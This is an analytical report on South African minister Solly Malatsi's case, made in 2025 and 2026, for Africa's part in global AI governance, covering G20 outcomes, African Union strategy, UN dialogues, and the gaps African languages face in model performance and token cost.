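# Solly Malatsi on Africa's Part in Global AI Governance

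## Who Solly Malatsi is and where he has spoken about AI

Solly Malatsi has been South Africa's Minister of Communications and Digital Technologies since July 2024. In 2025 South Africa chaired the G20, a forum of 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union, and Malatsi hosted the other members' digital ministers. In speeches to them and at African technology events, he has argued that Africa should help write the international rules for artificial intelligence, and that gaps in languages, data and computing power keep it out. Those rules are usually called global AI governance, a loose and mostly voluntary collection of principles, technical standards, declarations and organisations through which governments try to steer how AI is built and used.

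### The ministry and the coalition

AI is a small part of Malatsi's job. His department leads South Africa's digital policy, and Mzekandaba (2025), in *Malatsi vows to finalise SA's AI policy*, counted 11 state-owned entities under its oversight. One was the Post Office, which was then in business rescue, a legal procedure for companies close to insolvency. The most public dispute of his first year or so was about Starlink, the satellite internet service. The licensing law requires 30% ownership by historically disadvantaged groups, and Malatsi proposed letting foreign companies invest in local programmes instead. The public sent in more than 19,000 submissions, but the final decision lay with ICASA, the communications regulator.

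As communications minister, Malatsi can promise an AI policy but cannot enact one alone. He told Mzekandaba that the department publishes a framework, incorporates the public's comments and takes the text through a cluster of ministries to the full Cabinet. Only then can Parliament deal with it as a bill.

Malatsi belongs to the Democratic Alliance (DA) and, as Africa Confidential's *Mmoba Solomon Malatsi (Solly)* records, holds his post in the Government of National Unity. When he speaks abroad, he speaks for a government in which the DA is the junior partner. The African National Congress (ANC) leads the coalition, having lost its parliamentary majority in 2024 after thirty years in power. President Cyril Ramaphosa belongs to the ANC, as does Khusela Diko, who chairs Parliament's communications committee, according to the technology news site TechCentral.

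### How the G20 works and where AI fits into it

The G20 has no permanent staff. The presidency rotates among its members each year, and the country that holds it picks the themes, hosts the meetings and drafts the texts. South Africa's presidency began on 1 December 2024, according to The Citizen's *SA to host G20 meetings on digital economy, AI and innovation* (2025), and it was the first for an African country. The United States followed for 2026. Before the handover, Research ICT Africa asked in *RIA hosts United Nations Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025) how the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, could keep its partnerships going afterwards.

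That worry was fair, since a host has twelve months and its successor doesn't have to continue its work. The list in G20 Research Group's *Ministers Responsible for the Digital Economy* runs from Düsseldorf in 2017 through Argentina, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Italy, Indonesia, India and Brazil to Cape Town. In *Second meeting of the Digital Economy Working Group*, Malatsi presented South Africa's year as continuing a developing-country agenda that Indonesia, India and Brazil had set in the three years before.

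South Africa was the only African member of the G20 until 2023, when the African Union, whose members include every recognised state on the continent, gained its own seat. In *3rd meeting of G20 task force on AI, data, governance and innovation*, Malatsi's deputy minister, Gungubele, called South Africa's G20 presidency "an African presidency" and wanted continental frameworks, including the African Union's 2024 Continental AI Strategy, to inform its priorities.

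Two G20 groups dealt with AI in 2025. One was the Digital Economy Working Group, a standing group whose officials prepare the yearly meeting of digital ministers. These meetings began in 2017, according to *G20 Digital Economy Ministers' Meeting and AI Task Force Ministers' Meeting Held* (2025), from Japan's economy ministry, METI. The group's four themes in 2025 were connectivity, small firms, AI, and digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as digital identity and payments.

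South Africa added the AI Task Force, whose full title is the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation for Sustainable Development. *South Africa sets its ambitious G20 agenda for digital public infrastructure* (Opp and Massally, 2025) described it as new. Gungubele told delegates in Limpopo province in June 2025 that AI was coming up in the G20's work on tourism, health, education and climate. He said the Task Force was to follow it across those groups, keep their language consistent and advise them, without taking over their work. His example was a hackathon that the tourism group had proposed.

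The Working Group treated AI as one of four digital subjects, while the Task Force treated it as part of every subject. In practice the two overlapped heavily, and Malatsi's department hosted both, often in the same building in the same week. The Citizen gives the September timetable in Cape Town: Working Group officials from the 22nd to the 24th, Task Force officials on the 25th and 26th, digital ministers on the 29th, Task Force ministers on the morning of the 30th, and a conference on AI for Africa that afternoon and the next day. Each ministerial meeting ended with a chair's statement, a summary that the host issues on its own authority.

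### What he has said, and to whom

Malatsi's main public statements on AI run as follows.

- 7 April 2025, Gqeberha, to delegates of both G20 groups: Malatsi asked members to support AI in low-resource languages, those with little digital text or speech for a model to learn from. He also announced the AI for Africa Initiative, a voluntary platform for cooperation.
- 9 June 2025, to the third Working Group meeting: he warned that AI could reinforce inequality and argued for systems that reflect African languages, according to Research ICT Africa's *Minister Malatsi sets bold digital agenda at G20 Working Group meeting*.
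- 5 August 2025, to officials, academics and companies at a Google event: he called for "South African AI for South Africa", as TechAfrica News reported in *Minister Malatsi Calls for a United, Inclusive Approach to AI* (2025).
- 29 September 2025, Cape Town, to the G20's digital ministers: Malatsi, in *Opening address G20 Digital Economy Working Group*, reviewed the year's work and encouraged investment in local language models and open-source tools.
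- 30 September 2025, Cape Town, to the ministers of the AI Task Force: he called AI "a profound transformative force" and the Task Force a cornerstone of the presidency, in the extract that survives as the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Minister Malatsi Opens G20 AI Task Force* (2025).
- 10 November 2025, Cape Town, to African communications ministers: he asked for models trained on African data, computing capacity within Africa and fair payment for cultural material, as Mzekandaba reported in *AI models must be trained to understand Africa's diversity* (2025).
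- 11 November 2025, Cape Town, to the Africa Tech Festival, an industry gathering: he named three foundations that Africa needs before it can take part in AI, namely affordable connections and devices, reliable digital public infrastructure, and digital literacy. The report is Xinhua's *Africa Tech Festival kicks off in South Africa* (2025).
- May 2026, to Parliament: he explained why he had withdrawn the draft national AI policy, TechCentral reported.
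- July 2026, to a Huawei event in South Africa: AI is neither a threat to fear nor a trend to follow lightly, in the paraphrase of Odendaal (2026), in *South Africa urged to scale up AI adoption across key sectors*.
- August 2026, to the press: he rejected the idea that South Africa must align with Washington or Beijing, as van Rooyen reported in *Solly Malatsi stakes South Africa's AI future on staying neutral* (2026). He answered further questions from TechCentral later that month.
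- September 2026, on the national policy again: at the GovTech conference he promised a new draft by March 2027, according to Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*. His account of how the first one collapsed appeared days later in Whitehead (2026), in *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*.

In 2025 Malatsi mostly made a case for the continent, except at the Google event, where the subject was South Africa. In 2026 he mostly answered questions about his own government's policy and its position between the great powers. His argument about Africa's part in AI governance therefore comes from a handful of appearances between April and November 2025.

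The Gqeberha text is undated, but *SA advocates for linguistic equity in AI at G20* (2025), from the government news agency SAnews, gives the date as Monday 7 April. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies dates the speech at the opening of the Task Force ministers' meeting to Tuesday 30 September 2025. METI, whose deputy director-general for IT strategy attended, lists the two days of ministerial meetings as Monday and Tuesday. The African Union's deputy chairperson, Haddadi, spoke at the AI for Africa event on the same day as the opening, and the text of that speech, *Keynote Statement*, is also headed "Tuesday 30 September". One news report says the Task Force meeting opened on a Monday, which cannot be right. The reporter probably confused it with the digital ministers' meeting the day before.

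Malatsi travelled in November 2026 but gave no major speech on Africa and AI. Patel (2026), in *After AI policy setback, Malatsi takes SA's AI ambitions to Silicon Valley*, reported that he had joined President Ramaphosa's delegation to California. Ramaphosa gave the address there, *South African AI opportunity conference*. Malatsi was absent when the Africa Tech Festival opened in Cape Town on 17 November. Deputy President Mashatile (2026), in his opening address by video, *29th Africa Tech Festival*, listed him among the dignitaries "in absentia".

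### Which words are his

Only two of these speeches are available in full, the Gqeberha speech and the address of 29 September, both on the government's website. They are the best evidence of what Malatsi thinks, or at least of what he was willing to say as minister. Direct quotations in news reports come next, though they are better evidence of his position than of his exact words. For instance, Mzekandaba quotes him as saying at the forum of 10 November that AI "must embrace the diversity of African languages", while IT-Online has "must work in Africa's languages" in what is plainly the same sentence. Reporters' paraphrases are weaker still. Everything about AI in the account of the June meeting is paraphrase, and the long quotations there concern connectivity and digital public infrastructure.

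This report does not count official texts from South Africa's G20 presidency as Malatsi's own words, even where they are printed beside his quotations. Harmse's *G20 Task Force Three* quotes Malatsi alongside passages from the concept note that set out the Task Force's agenda. The article's warning about data and power in the hands of a few multinational corporations comes from the note, while the sentences quoted from Malatsi are about health systems, farming and education. Likewise, the call for the "meaningful participation of developing countries" comes from the G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025) on the Task Force meeting, which South Africa issued as host.

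Several other South Africans make a similar case, so the same care applies to them. Mondli Gungubele, the deputy minister, opened the Task Force's own session in Gqeberha (Gungubele, *G20 Task Force on AI, Data, Governance, and Innovation for Sustainable Development*) and spoke at the later one in Limpopo. The science minister, Blade Nzimande, led the delegation to Shanghai in July 2026 for China's World Artificial Intelligence Conference and its high-level meetings on AI governance, according to the South African Government's *Minister Blade Nzimande undertakes an official visit* (2026). Ambassador Nkosi speaks for the country at the United Nations.

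Since July 2026, South Africa has also had a Special Envoy for Technology and AI, Mariéme Jamme, who founded iamtheCODE, a movement that teaches coding and AI skills to women and girls. As SAnews reported in *South Africa appoints Mariéme Jamme as AI special envoy* (2026), the role is honorary and non-executive, and the announcement came from the office of Sindisiwe Chikunga, the minister for women, youth and persons with disabilities, not from Malatsi's. Chikunga's department said at the time that AI's future could not be left to "only a handful of countries or institutions", a statement that might easily be misattributed to Malatsi.

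Malatsi's view is now common in the South African government, and Deputy President Paul Mashatile has come closest to his wording. SAnews' *Africa urged to build the digital future, not just consume it* (2026) reports that Mashatile told the 2026 festival that Africans "cannot be just consumers of technologies developed elsewhere". Fifteen months earlier, TechAfrica News had quoted Malatsi as saying, "Let us not merely consume AI developed elsewhere".

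### His argument in brief

Malatsi has never set the argument out step by step. Put together from Malatsi at Gqeberha and from the quotations in Mzekandaba, it leads to the conclusion that Africa should help write the international rules for AI and that the G20 should help it acquire the means. The premises are these:

1. AI is already changing how people work, communicate and make decisions, and it can widen the divides between them as easily as close them.
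2. Developers train most AI models on a tiny fraction of the world's 7,000 or more languages, chiefly English, and this threatens to exclude billions of people from the economy that AI is creating.
3. To correct this, African countries need datasets, skilled people and computing capacity of their own, and they cannot rely solely on other countries' investment plans to provide them.
4. Developing countries have stood too long at the edge of technological revolutions, and pooled support from G20 members, international organisations and African institutions can enable Africa to contribute to global AI governance and shape it.

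## What a say in AI rules means, and what the G20 and the African Union offered

At Gqeberha in April 2025, Malatsi told G20 delegates that the AI for Africa Initiative would pool their support so that Africa "contributes to and shapes global AI governance". That could mean that African governments attend the meetings where states discuss AI, that they get their own wording into the resulting texts, or that they keep the right to regulate AI at home, whatever anyone else agrees. A government can attend a summit without influencing the text, and it can pass its own AI law without attending at all.

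### What Malatsi claimed at Gqeberha

Most of the speech is about influence. Malatsi wanted to put the Global South at the centre of "shaping a just digital future", and the strongest verb in his sentence about AI governance is "shapes". He hardly needed to argue for attendance, since South Africa was in the chair. He said almost nothing about the right to regulate at home. The closest he came was asking the Task Force how G20 countries could share best practice, including regulatory approaches and safety standards, and such sharing tends to make national rules more alike.

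The remedy he offered, though, was mostly to build capacity in skills, datasets and infrastructure. He did not explain how a new dataset would help a delegate get a sentence into a declaration. The most likely link is expertise, since a country with its own researchers can send people who can argue about a technical clause.

One of the speech's two main appeals is to Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy that ties each person's humanity to other people's. Malatsi gave the usual gloss, "I am because we are", and concluded from it that collective progress is incomplete while billions of people remain offline. This works well as an argument for sharing the benefits of technology, because it gives rich countries a stake in connecting poor ones, but it is weaker as an argument for sharing authority. A foreign company could satisfy it by connecting every village in Africa on generous terms, even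 if Africans had written none of the rules. To support shared authority, the argument needs a further premise that Malatsi didn't supply, perhaps that nobody fully belongs to a community if they have no part in its decisions.

Malatsi also appealed to precedent. He credited Indonesia's 2022 presidency with work on connectivity and pandemic recovery, India's in 2023 with promoting digital public infrastructure, and Brazil's in 2024 with work on AI for sustainable development and reducing inequality, which South Africa then adopted as one of its own themes. This is decent evidence that a developing country in the chair can put a subject on the G20's agenda and that the subject can stay there. Digital public infrastructure was still one of the four themes two years after India's presidency. But each of these hosts handed over to another developing country with much the same interests, so we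 can't tell from this precedent what happens when the chair passes to a government that disagrees.

### The Continental AI Strategy

Nine months before Gqeberha, the African Union had set out what participation would require. Its Executive Council adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) at a session in Accra on 18 and 19 July 2024. The strategy has five aims: to use AI for development, to limit its risks, to build African capabilities, to cooperate within the continent and beyond it, and to attract investment. Fifteen action areas follow from these aims, and the fourteenth is African participation in global AI governance.

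The timetable runs from 2025 to 2030. It sets aside 2025 and 2026 for governance frameworks, national strategies and fundraising, and 2027 for a review. The core projects start in 2028. The African Union asks its member states to write national AI strategies, train and keep specialists, declare AI a national priority, fund it domestically, support start-ups and draft flexible rules for the safety of advanced systems. It gives them the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for carrying out the strategy. Only six member states had a stand-alone AI strategy at the time: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. South Africa withdrew its draft policy in 2026 and now promises a new draft for March 2027, after the period set aside for national strategies.

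The African Union's discussion of global AI rules starts with the obstacles to attending meetings. Most meetings take place in cities in developed countries, where travel is expensive. African officials often don't hear about the events and lack the technical background to follow some of the discussions. The African Union also cites brain drain, because African experts are already at the centre of these forums, presumably working for others. Its remedies include training for diplomats and communications ministries, a coordinating body led by the African Union Commission, workshops to agree common African positions before major events, and bids by member states to host such events.

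Set beside the Gqeberha speech, the two cases compare as follows.

| Subject | African Union, July 2024 | Malatsi, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Member states at home, the Commission abroad | G20 members, international organisations and African institutions together |
| What Africa lacks | Electricity, broadband, computing power, data, skills | Connectivity, AI skills, datasets, infrastructure |
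| Language | Not the heading of any of the fifteen action areas | His main example of what is wrong with AI |
| Dangers | Bias, disinformation, job losses, threats to peace, existential risks | Bias, misinformation, concentration of power |
| Route to influence | Common positions agreed before major meetings | A G20 presidency that speaks for the continent |
| Ubuntu | One of the African values that AI should respect | The guiding idea of the presidency |

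Malatsi repeats almost the whole list of missing resources. He adds an emphasis on language and a practical mechanism, the Initiative. This fits the African Union's advice to use its G20 membership for partnerships on AI. He also mentions the idea of a global fund for AI and digital innovation, without proposing one outright.

More awkwardly, Malatsi says nothing about what African governments owe the project, or about agreeing a position with them first. He doesn't name the African Union or its strategy, only "our own African institutions", although his deputy invoked the strategy two months later. If the presidency claims to carry the continent's voice but has no way of finding out what the continent's governments want, South Africa is in practice speaking for more than fifty other countries. That may be harmless when the subject is datasets, which everybody wants, but it would matter more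 if the subject were how strictly to regulate.

Haddadi, the African Union Commission's deputy chairperson, put the claim to influence more boldly in Cape Town on 30 September 2025, saying that full membership of the G20 was a responsibility for "co-authoring outcomes" rather than a courtesy. Haddadi also supplied the step missing from Malatsi's speech, arguing that governance without sovereignty and participation is "merely administration". Sovereignty here means agency through investment in infrastructure and computing power, control of data, and African-owned intellectual property, so that Africa can enter partnerships "from a position of strength". This is an argument about bargaining, since people listen more to a partner who could manage alone than to one who can't. However, Haddadi's speech ended with a call for support for the AI for Africa Initiative, so Africa would build that strength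 partly with other people's help.

### What the G20 gave

The Task Force ministers met in Cape Town on the same day, and the chair's statement that South Africa issued afterwards covers both influence and the right to regulate. The G20 statement twice uses the phrase "meaningful participation". In diplomatic language, this means real influence on a decision, not just attendance. One passage calls for all nations to participate meaningfully in shaping the "global AI landscape", a term vague enough to include almost anything. The other concerns developing countries' participation in global AI governance, which is much closer to what Malatsi had asked for.

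Neither passage specifies a vote, a seat or a share, though the G20 has been specific about representation elsewhere. In its *Leaders’ Declaration* (2025), issued at the Johannesburg summit on 22 November, the G20 welcomed a 25th chair on the executive board of the International Monetary Fund to strengthen the voice of sub-Saharan Africa. Part of the difficulty is that AI governance has no board to add a chair to.

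The statement is firmer on the right to regulate. It accepts that countries need to cooperate, but it also calls jurisdictions "entitled to develop, adopt and regulate AI" within the limits of international law. An African government can rely on that wording without anyone's money or permission, but so can every other government, including one that wants hardly any rules. The wording also doesn't help a regulator deal with a company whose models run on servers abroad.

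The African Union developed the AI for Africa Initiative with the South African presidency as a "voluntary platform" for cooperation between the G20 and the African Union. It is open to companies and civil society as well as governments. Its four building blocks are computing power, talent and training, representative datasets, and infrastructure. Resources are to come from voluntary technical or financial contributions and from long-term investment partnerships.

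The other new body was the Technology Policy Assistance Facility, which UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, set up under the South African presidency. It helps governments write AI policies, drawing on research and on other countries' experience. Because it offers advice rather than hardware, it mainly helps countries exercise the right to regulate, which requires ministries that can draft workable rules.

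In texts like these the verbs carry much of the meaning. To "note" or "acknowledge" something commits a government to less than to "welcome" it, and both bodies changed verbs between September and November:

- The ministers' meeting "acknowledged" the AI for Africa Initiative. The leaders "welcome the launch" of it.
- The ministers' meeting "welcomed" the UNESCO facility. The leaders only "note" it.
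- On computing power for African countries, the September text has "We will promote access". The November text has "We encourage the promotion of access".

The leaders' declaration used a warmer verb for the Initiative than the September chair's statement did, but promised less. The September promise never carried much weight, because a chair's statement binds only the chair. The leaders' declaration has more standing, but IISD's *G20 leaders push solidarity, equality, sustainability for inclusive growth* reports that the United States stayed away from the summit, and allAfrica's *What Africa Stands to Gain from the Historic G20 Leaders' Declaration* (2025) reports that Argentina opposed the declaration.

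The two texts' passages on the Initiative give no sum, donor, amount of computing power or date. They also include no request for members to report what they give, so nobody can tell from them whether the voluntary platform is delivering anything.

South Africa did fairly well at influencing the wording. Ubuntu appears in the second paragraph of the leaders' declaration, and another paragraph is almost entirely about the Initiative. The African Union and Research ICT Africa, a policy institute in Cape Town, also helped write an annex on data governance, which the ministers' meeting "noted". The declaration's section on AI leaves out "meaningful participation". The leaders instead recognised "the need to incorporate the voices of developed and developing countries", which is weaker because it doesn't include a share in the decision.

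The chair then passed to the United States. Days after the Johannesburg summit, President Donald Trump announced that South Africa would not be invited to the 2026 summit in Miami. The African Union holds its own seat, so its advice to build on that membership looks prudent. A claim to influence based on one country's year as host can end when the chair changes hands. The new host was also unlikely to take up a call for shared rules. At the United Nations in September 2026, Trump said, "I'm not going to stifle growth", according to Channel Africa's *SA calls for Africa to be involved in AI research, governance*.

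### New Delhi and Geneva

Two gatherings outside the G20 gave African governments another chance to influence AI rules in 2026. One was the AI Impact Summit, which India held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February. It was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the first in the Global South. Rai (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, counted delegations from more than 80 countries. Policymakers from Africa and Asia opened the programme with a session on cooperation in AI governance, according to CUTS's *The Talk* (2026), and ITWeb Africa's *Global South wins hearts at India AI Impact Summit* reported that delegates from Ghana and Uganda called for stronger partnerships. African delegates attended and had some say over the programme, but it is harder to tell whether they changed the final declaration.

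The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, comes closer to what Malatsi had in mind. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, following the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation. Every government has an equal seat, and developing countries take part "not as observers", in the words of ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

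Not every country with a seat at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance appears to have attended. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe all 193 UN members at one table. But Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, told reporters on the first day that some countries were still missing, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Global Network Initiative, in *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, says only that participants came from more than 100 countries. Namibia sent its communications minister, Emma Theofelus, according to Simeon (2026) in *Namibia joins global talks on AI governance in Geneva*. There is no sign that Malatsi took part in New Delhi or Geneva, though he may have.

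The Geneva meeting produced a summary by the two co-chairs, so those who did go had no treaty or declaration to amend. UN ODET's *Co-Chairs' Summary* lists four areas of emerging agreement, two of which are similar to what came out of Gqeberha: that countries need "capacity, not access alone", and that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide who can develop and govern AI. ITU reported that in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. Governments in general evidently share Malatsi's priorities, but it is less clear that the people they represent do. CIPESA (2026), an African digital rights group, wants a meaningful role for the communities that AI affects most, which a minister's seat in Geneva doesn't guarantee.

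Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised were mildly encouraged. More than one saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the talk abstract. The Dialogue is mandated to hold only one more session, in New York in May 2027. A UN fund for AI is also planned, but Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, could not give reporters a figure for it.

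South Africa kept pressing its own case through other people, although the African Union wants a common position from the whole continent. Molobela's *SA calls for global guardrails on artificial intelligence at UNGA81* (2026) reported in September that Mxolisi Nkosi, the country's ambassador to the United Nations, wanted the General Assembly to commit countries to working on a global framework. Nkosi's reasons differed from Malatsi's, as he talked about uncontrolled models and "rogue behaviour by AI systems". The African Union's strategy at least touches on these dangers, but the Gqeberha speech does not. South Africa's special envoy for technology and AI also has a brief for "responsible AI governance", according to ITWeb's *SA appoints special envoy for AI and tech* (2026).

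### Whether a seat matters without machines

The South African Institute of International Affairs, a think tank, argues in *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* (2026) that "authority follows ownership". Whoever owns the infrastructure sets the terms, and countries that own little of it have sovereignty only on the owners' terms. On this view, a say in the rules matters little without ownership, and the G20 gave Africa wording while leaving the costly infrastructure to voluntary efforts. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), delivered in Geneva, the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, likewise asked for commitments backed by financing and measurable progress.

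The reply is that norms come first and shape what follows. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) acknowledges that the UN Dialogue can't make binding decisions, but values its power to set the agenda and create shared expectations of how states behave. The Global Digital Compact gives this view some support. It was only a set of commitments in 2024, but within two years it had produced a scientific panel and a forum open to every government. However, none of that supplied chips to African data centres, and the Johannesburg wording on computing power got weaker as it went up to the leaders.

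Still, "authority follows ownership" is too strong as a general rule. Baerbock gave reporters a counterexample in Geneva. Users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had been able to make it undress women and girls in photographs. By her account in the United Nations transcript, India objected and the feature was soon disabled. India doesn't own Grok or the machines it runs on, but xAI didn't want to lose the Indian market.

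Africa has about as many people as India, 1.46 billion by the African Union's count, but half of them are offline and they live under more than fifty governments. One African country's regulator making the same demand would have much less leverage. Research ICT Africa wants African delegations to arrive with one position and insist on the Continental AI Strategy as their common baseline, because otherwise each country will negotiate alone with the big regulatory powers. Agreeing on a position costs far less than a data centre, and it is the part of the African Union's plan that Malatsi left out at Gqeberha. The next chance to try it is the New York session, where the Geneva co-chairs say member states will decide on "common understandings" about AI governance. That would give African governments a text to influence.

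## Languages, data and computing power as conditions of taking part

The argument about languages takes up only four sentences of the Gqeberha speech. With the unspoken steps filled in, it goes like this:

1. People speak over 7,000 languages, and developers train most models on a handful of them, chiefly English.
2. A model works worse in a language that is scarce in its training data.
3. Many speakers of those languages can't simply switch to one that the model handles well.
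4. Language therefore "threatens to exclude billions from the AI-driven digital economy".
5. Companies won't fix this unprompted, so G20 members should support AI in low-resource languages and "share data and tools".

Malatsi gave the number of languages, described the threat to billions and made the request to the G20. His argument also depends on claims he left out about how models perform, whether people can switch and what companies will do.

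### From 7,000 languages to billions of people

The number of languages is a poor guide to how many people lose out, because a few languages have very many speakers. *AfriScience-MT* (Abdulmumin, Gwadabe and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of native speakers of just six African languages at over 200 million. Africa's entire population is under two billion, so Malatsi's "billions" must also include much of Asia or people who are offline for other reasons.

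Speaking a language other than English at home does not shut a person out either. Only one in ten South Africans speak English at home, as Mzekandaba notes, but many more use it at school or work. The argument depends on how many people with a phone and a connection are kept from using AI by language alone. Malatsi gave no estimate of that number.

Malatsi said 2.9 billion people were offline, crediting the figure to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technologies. That figure was out of date and at least 600 million too high. ITU (2025) counted 2.2 billion people offline in 2025 and gave a revised figure of 2.3 billion for 2024. The latest release, ITU (2026), gives 2.1 billion for 2025 and 2 billion for 2026.

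His explanation of why people are offline has held up better. He said most offline people live within range of a mobile network but can't afford data or a device, or lack the skills. ITU estimates that 97% of the world's people live within reach of at least 3G. The roughly 250 million out of range are a small part of the 2 billion people offline. In the least developed countries, the median price of a mobile data plan is 6.1% of average income, three times the usual affordability target.

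Two published figures suggest that very little of the web is in African languages. T20 South Africa's *AI and Africa*, a commentary from the network of think tanks that advises the G20, puts the share at 0.02% of internet content. *MWC25 Kigali* (2025), from the mobile operators' association GSMA, puts it at less than 0.1% of online resources, compared with 53% in English. Neither publication cites a source or explains whether its figure refers to sites, pages or words, and it isn't clear whether either counts Arabic as an African language. Both figures could be correct, since 0.02% is less than 0.1%, but neither is reliable enough to support a precise argument.

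Malatsi called the imbalance "not just a cultural loss" but "a practical barrier", and he raised it as an issue of AI governance. That covers three harms. Cultural loss means stories, idioms and knowledge fall out of use, or appear in models without the community's consent. Poor service means a farmer who asks about crop disease in isiZulu gets a worse answer than one who asks in English. Lack of influence means Africans have no part in writing the rules. These harms are separate, because a company in California could give the farmer an excellent answer without paying anyone for the folk tales in its training data, and without any African having a say in how governments regulate it.

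In California in November 2026, President Ramaphosa framed the argument mostly around service. He named seven South African languages and warned that a system that works poorly in them "will not serve all our people equally", according to SAnews' *AI development must reflect African realities and languages* (2026). Unequal service is also the harm that researchers have measured best.

### How well leading models handle African languages

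*AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a fact-checking test of more than 18,000 claims in ten African languages and English. For the part on culture and news, native speakers chose Wikipedia and news articles written in each language and wrote claims that the articles supported, refuted or left open. Three annotators then labelled each claim. When given the relevant evidence, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 picked the right label for about 98% of these claims in English and 82% on average in the African languages, including isiZulu. This gap is too wide to dismiss, though some of it may come from differences between the articles used in each language.

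AI models also perform much better in some African languages than in others. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) collected the scores of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on three standard tests. The model averaged 74% in Swahili, 63% in isiZulu and 37% in Wolof, a major language of Senegal. Performance also depends on the task. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) says that Google's Gemini 2.0 sorted Swahili and isiZulu texts by topic about as well as English ones, but that translation into African languages was much harder for the models it covers.

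The premise about performance is sound, but the argument Malatsi builds on it is open to the objection that general models are getting better at these languages without anyone in Africa building them. Abdulmumin and colleagues had professional translators put plain-language summaries of 230 scientific papers into six African languages, coining terms where none existed. They then scored machine translations of the same material with COMET, which estimates how a human would rate a translation, with higher scores being better. From English into isiZulu, with no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 58.3 and the later GPT-5.4 scored 63.2. With ten examples, GPT-5.4 averaged 68.3 across all six languages in both directions. AfriqueLlama, an open model adapted to African languages, scored 48.8, partly because it tended to stray from the source text.

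This weakens the case for African models more than the case for African data. M2M100, a small translation model, rose from 42.6 to 62.6 after training on the new translations. NLLB, another small model, rose from 65.9 to 67.3, within a point of GPT-5.4. With good data, a cheap specialised model can nearly match a leading general one on single sentences, although the big commercial models kept their lead on whole documents.

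The objection is also weaker for small languages. In *Sunflower*, Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) argue that leading developers serve the languages with the most speakers first. Their Ugandan team built two models and reported that these understood most of Uganda's languages better than any other model at the time. The team started from Qwen 3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so they needed local data and expertise but didn't have to build a model from scratch. If G20 money is scarce, it will probably do more for a language like Wolof than for isiZulu, which the large companies are already working to support better.

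### What it costs to process isiZulu

Even where a model is accurate, it can cost more to use in an African language. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that may be a whole word or a fragment of one. Software called a tokenizer divides the text, keeping strings of letters that were common in its training text as single tokens and breaking up the rest, so most English words stay more or less whole. It breaks isiZulu words into more tokens because isiZulu text is scarce and because the language puts into one long word what English spreads over several, as in *ngiyakuthanda* ("I love you").

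Somide ran the same sentences through GPT-5's tokenizer in many languages and found 1.218 tokens per English word and 2.749 per isiZulu word. Somide treats the ratio, 2.26, as the extra cost. This ratio overstates the extra cost for isiZulu, which needs fewer words than English to say the same thing. In the corpus of Abdulmumin and colleagues, the same texts contain 179,517 words in English and 139,510 in isiZulu, or 777 isiZulu words for every 1,000 English ones.

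The table applies this correction to one of Somide's scenarios, a chat service that handles a million queries a month. Each query and answer contains as much content as 1,000 English words. The table uses June 2026 prices of $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million tokens written.

| | English | isiZulu |
|---|---|---|
| Words for the same content | 1,000 | 777 |
| Tokens per word | 1.218 | 2.749 |
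| Tokens for the same content | 1,218 | 2,136 |
| Cost of the service per year | about $183,000 | about $320,000 |

The real penalty is therefore a factor of about 1.75. This figure is approximate because the word and token counts come from different texts. The isiZulu answer also takes about 1.75 times as long to generate, and only 57% as much content fits in the model's context window.

Companies can shrink this penalty. When Meta enlarged its tokenizer's vocabulary between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, the average ratio for Amharic and Tigrinya, which use the Ethiopic script, fell from 9.26 to 3.24. A buyer's choice of model can also affect the cost more than the language does. By Somide's figures, a chat service in Amharic on Google's Gemma 4 costs $49,500 a year, less than the same service in English on GPT-5. Across 15 languages, Somide found no link between token cost and accuracy, so better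 tokenizers won't by themselves make answers more accurate.

### The ministers' forum and payment for culture

Malatsi made his most detailed proposals on data and computing power on 10 November 2025, at a forum of African communications ministers in Cape Town that his department hosted with the African Telecommunications Union. Mzekandaba quotes him at the greatest length. Malatsi told the ministers that Africa "can't solely rely on the investment agenda of other countries" and must invest in models trained on African data and languages. He wanted AI to be as useful in Chichewa, Swahili or isiZulu as in English, and to take account of African climates, health burdens and informal economies. To achieve this, he asked for public and private investment in local computing capacity, regional cloud centres and the energy to run them. He also wanted researchers and start-ups to have access to compute,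 and datasets to come with rules on consent, privacy and community oversight.

The word "solely" does not rule out outside money, and one of the languages he named has since received some. In June 2026 the World Bank, with support from the Gates Foundation, launched a project to bring Chichewa into AI models in Malawi (Whitehead, 2026, *World Bank and Gates Foundation Launch Initiative to Bring Chichewa Into AI*). Whether such a project serves Malawi's agenda or the funders' depends largely on who may use the data afterwards, and on what terms.

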